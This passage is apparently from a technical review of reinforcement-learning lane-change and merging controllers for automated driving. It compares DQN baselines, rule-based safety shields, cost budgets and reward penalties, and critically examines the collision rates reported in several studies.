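| Lagrangian DQN | 96.9 | 57.1 | 40.0 | 37.9 | 48.7 | 64.2 |
| Expert takeover | 89.1 | 48.2 | 97.8 | 78.1 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Safe-action check | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 38.0 | 89.7 | 66.6 |
| Safe-action check with mappings | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.8 |
| Full system | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 95.4 | 92.7 |

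The plain DQN is a weak baseline in two-lane traffic. It crashed in 91.4% of episodes after 500,000 training steps, whereas Toadere's plain DQNs crashed in about 20% of episodes on a three-lane road in another simulator. Nageshrao and colleagues also had a plain agent that always crashed, but a network this bad may have a poorly chosen reward or too little training. A larger collision penalty might have prevented many of the crashes, but Yan and colleagues did not report results for a range of penalties. The increase in crash-free episodes from 8.6% to 100% therefore overstates what the check would add to a well-tuned DQN.

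The same plain DQN looks much safer in ordinary merging, with 97.3% of episodes free of collisions. However, it merged successfully in only 59.3% of episodes, so in at least 38% it neither crashed nor merged.

In ordinary merging, the Lagrangian DQN and the expert-takeover system both crashed far more often than the plain DQN. Only 57.1% of the Lagrangian DQN's merging episodes were free of collisions, compared with 84.6% during training for that task, so the training record alone would not have revealed the problem. In ordinary two-lane traffic, however, it was much safer than the plain DQN. It did better than the plain DQN in three of the six tests and worse in the rest. Yan and colleagues note that its results varied widely between tasks but do not identify the cause.

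### When other drivers cut in

Forced lane changes reduced the safe-action check from 100% to 38.0% in two-lane traffic, probably because of how the rule assigns cars to lanes. It counts a car that is cutting in as part of the adjacent lane until the car crosses the line, so it may permit the "faster" action even as the gap ahead closes.

The mappings that adapt the two-lane system to other roads address this problem by counting a car near the lane line as being in both lanes. The check can then block "faster" before a car that is cutting in has finished moving over. With the mappings, the check kept 87.5% of these episodes free of collisions. The mappings also change how the controlled car completes or aborts its own lane changes, so the lane assignment may not explain the whole improvement.

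Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the full system in the two-lane test with forced lane changes. Without the mappings, the collision-free rate fell from 92.9% to 37.7%, almost exactly the rate of the simple check. The reward machine gives the agent its speed reward only while the safe-distance rule holds, and without it the rate was 87.1%. That version still had all eleven networks but did no better than the single network with the check and the mappings (87.5%), so the extra networks seem to have added nothing in this test.

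The remaining gain of five or six points came with the reward machine. This gain may be real, but Toadere's identically trained DQNs differed from each other by more than that, so confirming it would take a few more training runs of each version.

The full system had no collisions on ordinary multi-lane roads, at an average speed of 7.3 m/s. With forced lane changes, it collided in 13.4% of episodes, nearly twice its two-lane rate of 7.1%. In a middle lane, the program builds a two-lane view for each side and acts on the one with the higher Q-value. That view may leave out a car cutting in from the other side, which could explain the higher collision rate. Yan and colleagues did not test the baselines on multi-lane roads, so it is unclear whether a simpler system would have done better or worse there.

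The speed limit made all of these tests easier. The ego vehicle never drove faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h), and from that speed it can stop in 8.3 metres. At 30 m/s it would need 75 metres, but the agent only detects cars within 50 metres, so it could not stop in time for a stationary vehicle that had just come into range, whatever rule it followed.

The agent also received exact positions and speeds from the simulator. In the example above, overestimating the front car's speed by 2 m/s would lower the required gap from 7.1 to 4.9 metres. An error like that could allow an unsafe action, and none of these collision rates were measured with such errors present.

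### A shield that spends a cost budget

Yan and colleagues' rule is equally strict throughout the trip. Tomashevskiy instead gives the car a budget of cost for the whole episode and spreads what is left over the remaining steps. The shield, called CPSS, permits an action if its estimated cost is no higher than

$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t+\epsilon}\;g(d_t,\Delta_t)$$

Here $B$ is the budget, $C_t$ is the cost so far, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $g$ is at most 1. It shrinks when traffic is dense ($d_t$) or its density has just changed ($\Delta_t$), which makes the shield stricter. If an action fails the shield's check, the shield executes the action with the lowest predicted risk instead.

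With a cost budget of 5 over 40 steps and $g$ equal to 1, the limit for the first action is 5/40, or 0.125. If the first 10 steps use none of the budget, the limit rises to 5/30, or 0.167. If they use 2, it falls to 3/30, or 0.1.

The limit rises as long as the car incurs no cost, reaching 1 after 35 such steps. If no action can cost more than 1, the shield then permits every action for the last five steps unless $g$ tightens the limit. This is a reasonable way to account for a budget, but a crash in the last second of a trip is as harmful as one in the first.

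If every action stays within its limit and the cost estimates are accurate, the total cost can't exceed the budget, because each step can use only an equal share of what remains. Tomashevskiy's theorem requires the limits to add up to no more than the budget. In a cost-free run of 40 steps with $g$ equal to 1, they add up to about 21, but the total cost still stays within the budget. However, cost here measures closeness to other vehicles or the road edge, so the guarantee doesn't limit crashes. The guarantee also assumes that some fallback action always stays within the limit, which is false once a crash is unavoidable.

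Tomashevskiy tested one trained DQN with and without the shield in four highway-env tasks. In each task, traffic was either steady or changed to a mild, average or high degree. The table gives the collision rates, averaged over these four traffic conditions.

| Task | DQN | DQN with CPSS |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Highway | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Intersection | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Racetrack | 8.6% | 0.3% |
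| Average | 8.2% | 0.7% |

The comparison shows the effect of adding the shield, but not whether the budget helps, because none of the tables include a shield with a fixed limit. Such a shield might have prevented just as many crashes. The improvement was also weaker than the averages suggest in the merging traffic that changed the most, where the collision rate fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%.

The shield is meant to keep the car away from others, yet the minimum distance fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and condition. Tomashevskiy argues that the shield lets the car drive closer when this is safe. That could be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the large fall in proximity risk, a measure of near-unsafe situations, in the same tests.

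A simpler explanation is that some of the numbers are wrong. The merging results for the unshielded DQN already contain suspicious repetitions, and the shielded results contain more:

| Task and condition, with CPSS | Collision rate | Proximity risk | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, average change | 0.0191 | 0.0191 | 19.10 |
| Merging, high change | 0.0198 | 0.0198 | 19.80 |
| Racetrack, mild change | 0.0022 | 0.0218 | 2.18 |
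| Racetrack, average change | 0.0039 | 0.0392 | 3.92 |
| Racetrack, high change | 0.0045 | 0.0453 | 4.53 |

Three different measurements share the same digits five times, which would not happen by accident. The highway task, where the collision rate fell from 8.6% to 0.5%, seems least affected. That reduction is plausible for a shield given the exact position of every car, but someone should rerun the published code before relying on the result.

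### Trading collisions for abandoned manoeuvres

Yin and colleagues tested a shield that can prevent a crash by aborting the agent's attempt to join a platoon. The agent drives in a lane shared with human drivers, and the platoon travels in a lane reserved for automated vehicles. Every half second, the agent either changes lane or picks one of five accelerations between −2 and 2 m/s².

The shield allows the lane change only if the TTC is at least two seconds for both the last vehicle of the target platoon and the leader of the platoon behind. For a speed change, the TTC to the cars ahead and behind in the agent's own lane must be at least one second. The table covers the hardest traffic, with 2,000 vehicles an hour in the platoon lane.

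| Vehicles per hour in the shared lane | DQN: joined | DQN: abandoned | Double DQN: joined | Double DQN: abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93.7% | 6.1% | 97.1% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 93.3% | 6.5% | 96.3% | 3.4% |
| 1,500 | 92.8% | 7.0% | 96.3% | 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 91.6% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 4.3% |

The collision rate was 0.0% in all eight cases. Yin and colleagues explain that some of the abandoned attempts would have been successful joins with a low TTC rather than crashes. Still, giving up on a join is usually far less serious than a collision. The Double DQN abandoned about half as many attempts under the same shield, so the shield seems to cause fewer abandoned joins when the policy is better.

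The TTC penalty tested against the shield also lowered most of the collision rates. But with the penalty, both kinds of DQN joined successfully in less than 90% of attempts in this heavy traffic. They mostly failed by joining in the wrong place or never finishing. The shielded agents had almost no collisions and joined successfully more often.

This is good evidence for the shield, but the penalty could probably have worked better. The agent loses 100 points for a risky join, which cancels the 100-point bonus for joining. A smaller penalty might have given it more reason to try joining. The collision penalty of 10,000 points also has less effect than its size suggests, because the DQNs train with a version of the Huber loss.

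Another platooning study, *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026), trains several vehicles together with a multi-agent form of Q-learning and uses a mask to block lane changes with a TTC below 2.5 seconds. All three learning methods again had zero collisions in 100 test episodes at every share of automated vehicles. But the system also has a controller that keeps a safe distance, a rule that stops two automated vehicles from taking the same gap, and penalties for collisions and low TTCs. Any of these could have prevented crashes, so it's hard to tell whether the mask did. Rule-based lane changing had collision rates of up to 2%, and 100 episodes without a crash are too few to rule out a true rate that high for the learning methods.

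### Safety terms in the reward

Ran, Liang and Liu (2025), in *A safe lane-changing strategy for autonomous vehicles based on deep Q-networks*, tested a safety penalty at highway speeds of 90 to 120 km/h. Their DQN drives on a five-lane road in SUMO and replays its most informative experiences more often. The basic reward covers speed and comfort. The safety version adds −10 for a collision. After a lane change, it also adds −5 if the new gap is shorter than the distance the car covers in one second, or +2 if it is longer.

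The agent had 168 collisions in 600 training episodes (28%) without the safety terms and 43 (about 7%) with them. But the basic reward contains no collision penalty, so the experiment shows only that a reward that accounts for danger works better than one that doesn't. Testing whether the gap reward adds anything to an ordinary collision penalty would require a baseline that includes that penalty.

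The agent trained with the new reward had 43 collisions, compared with 41 and 40 for two earlier learning methods and 115 for SUMO's own lane-change model. The differences between the three learning methods could easily be due to chance, so they were about equally safe. The agent with the new reward had the lowest rate of unsafe lane changes (9.4%, against 9.8% for the next best method), but its reward directly penalises lane changes that leave too small a gap.

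All of these counts come from training, when the agent was still exploring, so they don't measure how often the finished policy crashes. The traffic also may not have been very dense. The simulation adds 2,100 vehicles an hour, and if they spread evenly over five lanes, one passes every 8.6 seconds in each lane. In Yin and colleagues' heaviest traffic, the interval was 1.8 seconds. But slow vehicles may have bunched together and made driving harder than it would be in evenly spaced traffic.

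### A cost network and a shield at an on-ramp

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, trained a separate cost network and combined it with a shield. In their highway-env simulation, all vehicles start at 17 to 27 m/s and the ego vehicle has a 70-metre merging zone.

The base learner is a discrete version of soft actor-critic, not a DQN. Like a DQN, it estimates a value for each action, but it also trains a second network that assigns each action a probability, and rewards that network for keeping its choices varied. A learned penalty weight multiplies the estimated cost, which covers collisions, predicted collisions and other risky situations.

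The shield predicts where the proposed action would take the car over the next five steps. If a merge would hit another vehicle, the shield brakes instead. It also slows the car when the car is stuck beside a vehicle in the target lane, and it cancels pointless steering back towards the ramp after the merge.

Li and colleagues trained in medium traffic and tested each method over 400 episodes at each density. The table gives the results for high density. From the third row onwards, each version builds on soft actor-critic and keeps the parts added in the rows above it.

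| Version | Collision rate | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | 0.013 | 87.0% | 0.50 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.010 | 94.5% | 0.44 |
| With cost network | 0.003 | 97.2% | 0.23 |
| With shield | 0.010 | 98.3% | 0.02 |
| With multi-step targets | 0.003 | 99.0% | 0.02 |

These rates are fractions of episodes, so 0.003 means 0.3%. In medium traffic, Li and colleagues' full system had 2 collisions in 400 runs, a rate of 0.005, or 0.5%. Their table gives this rate correctly, but one passage misprints it as 0.05.

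These rates are so low that the comparison depends on very few crashes. At the high density, the full system's rate corresponds to about one collision in 400 episodes and the dueling DQN's to about five. If the two were equally safe, a difference at least that large would still occur about 20% of the time. Li and colleagues trained five agents, and if the rates are averages over all five, the totals would be roughly 6 and 26 collisions in 2,000 episodes, which would be much stronger evidence that the full system is safer.

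Adding the cost network reduced collisions from about four in 400 to one. Adding the shield raised them back to four, and they fell again only when the training targets covered several future steps. The study therefore gives no evidence that the shield prevented crashes in the trained agent. The shield did cut the average cost from 0.23 to 0.02, but it blocks some of the same situations that count as cost. The success rate also partly measures cost, because a merge counts as successful only if its total cost stays below 0.5.

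Li and colleagues set the gap between cars to a safety distance plus $\rho$ times the rear car's speed, and call the traffic dense when $\rho$ is above 0.8. Under that formula, dense traffic has larger gaps than light traffic. But merging took longer and the dueling DQN succeeded less often in the traffic labeled dense, so the formula is probably a misprint and that traffic was in fact denser.

### Penalties, learned critics and rules compared

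The next table lists the comparisons that report a collision rate both with and without a safety module. The studies differ too much in speed, traffic and baseline to rank the modules by these numbers, but the comparison within each row is still useful.

| Module | Study | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety terms in the reward | Ran and colleagues | Five-lane highway, during training | 28% | 7% |
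| Learned penalty weight | Yan and colleagues | Two-lane | 91.4% | 3.1% |
| Learned penalty weight | Yan and colleagues | Merging | 2.7% | 42.9% |
| Safety critic and learned penalty weight | Schmidt and colleagues | Highway-Drive | 20% | 18% |
| Cost network and learned penalty weight | Li and colleagues | Merging, high density | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Safe-action check | Yan and colleagues | Two-lane | 91.4% | 0% |
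| Safe-action check | Yan and colleagues | Two-lane, forced | 95.0% | 62.0% |
| Shield with a cost budget | Tomashevskiy | Highway | 8.6% | 0.5% |

Rule-based checks reduced collisions most consistently. In ordinary traffic, they cut collisions to zero or nearly zero in the two-lane, merging and platoon-joining tests, and the only direct comparison between a TTC rule and a TTC penalty favoured the rule. But the rules always had exact positions and speeds, and most other drivers behaved predictably. When drivers cut in, results depended heavily on the quality of the rule. Changing how the system handles cars near the lane line, along with the other mappings, raised the collision-free rate from 38.0% to 87.5% with the same kind of network.

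Penalties are less reliable. They can prevent many crashes when the original agent had little reason to avoid them, but the same learned penalty greatly improved results in one of Yan and colleagues' tasks and greatly worsened them in another. Penalties also have different side effects from shields. In the platoon study, the penalty led to failed joins, while the shield led to abandoned ones.

There is much less evidence on learned critics. SafeDQN, the clearest test of a separate safety network with a DQN, barely changed the collision rate on Highway-Drive. On the other two highway tasks, the filtered results had no collisions with or without it. Baheri and colleagues found significantly fewer collisions when they added a learned predictor to a handwritten rule on a three-lane road. They tested with up to six nearby cars and published the collision counts only as a bar chart. Collisions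 rose with the number of cars, with or without the predictor. No test isolates the effect of SARAD's collision predictor, and Kalweit and colleagues' multi-step network predicted lane changes, not collisions.

*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains one DQN for safety and another for speed. The speed network can choose only among actions whose safety value is at least a set fraction of the best action's. If the best value is 10 and the fraction is 0.9, actions with a value of 9 or more remain available. This rule works only with positive values. If the best value were −10, the limit would be −9, and even the best action would fail. The tests involved pedestrians, so they don't show how the method would perform in dense vehicle traffic.

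More recent work tends to use learned risk estimates with agents other than deep Q-networks. *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections* (2026) builds on a multi-agent version of PPO, combining a safety critic with a predictive model, and reports a collision rate of 4.8% in dense mixed traffic. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) turns predicted collision risk into a reward for a soft actor-critic agent and reports fewer collisions and shorter waits than its baselines. In *SAFER* (2026), a planner scores 270 possible action sequences at each step, subtracting a learned estimate of collision risk from each score. In one example with a pedestrian, the chosen plan scored 19.8 points higher than the default, and 8.8 of those points came from the risk estimate.

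These systems show that learned risk estimates can influence driving decisions in difficult traffic, but not how much the same estimates would add to a DQN. None of the studies compares a plain DQN, a good distance rule and a learned critic used as a filter in traffic where other drivers cut in. The simplest rule failed most badly in that kind of traffic, and a critic would have the most to add there.
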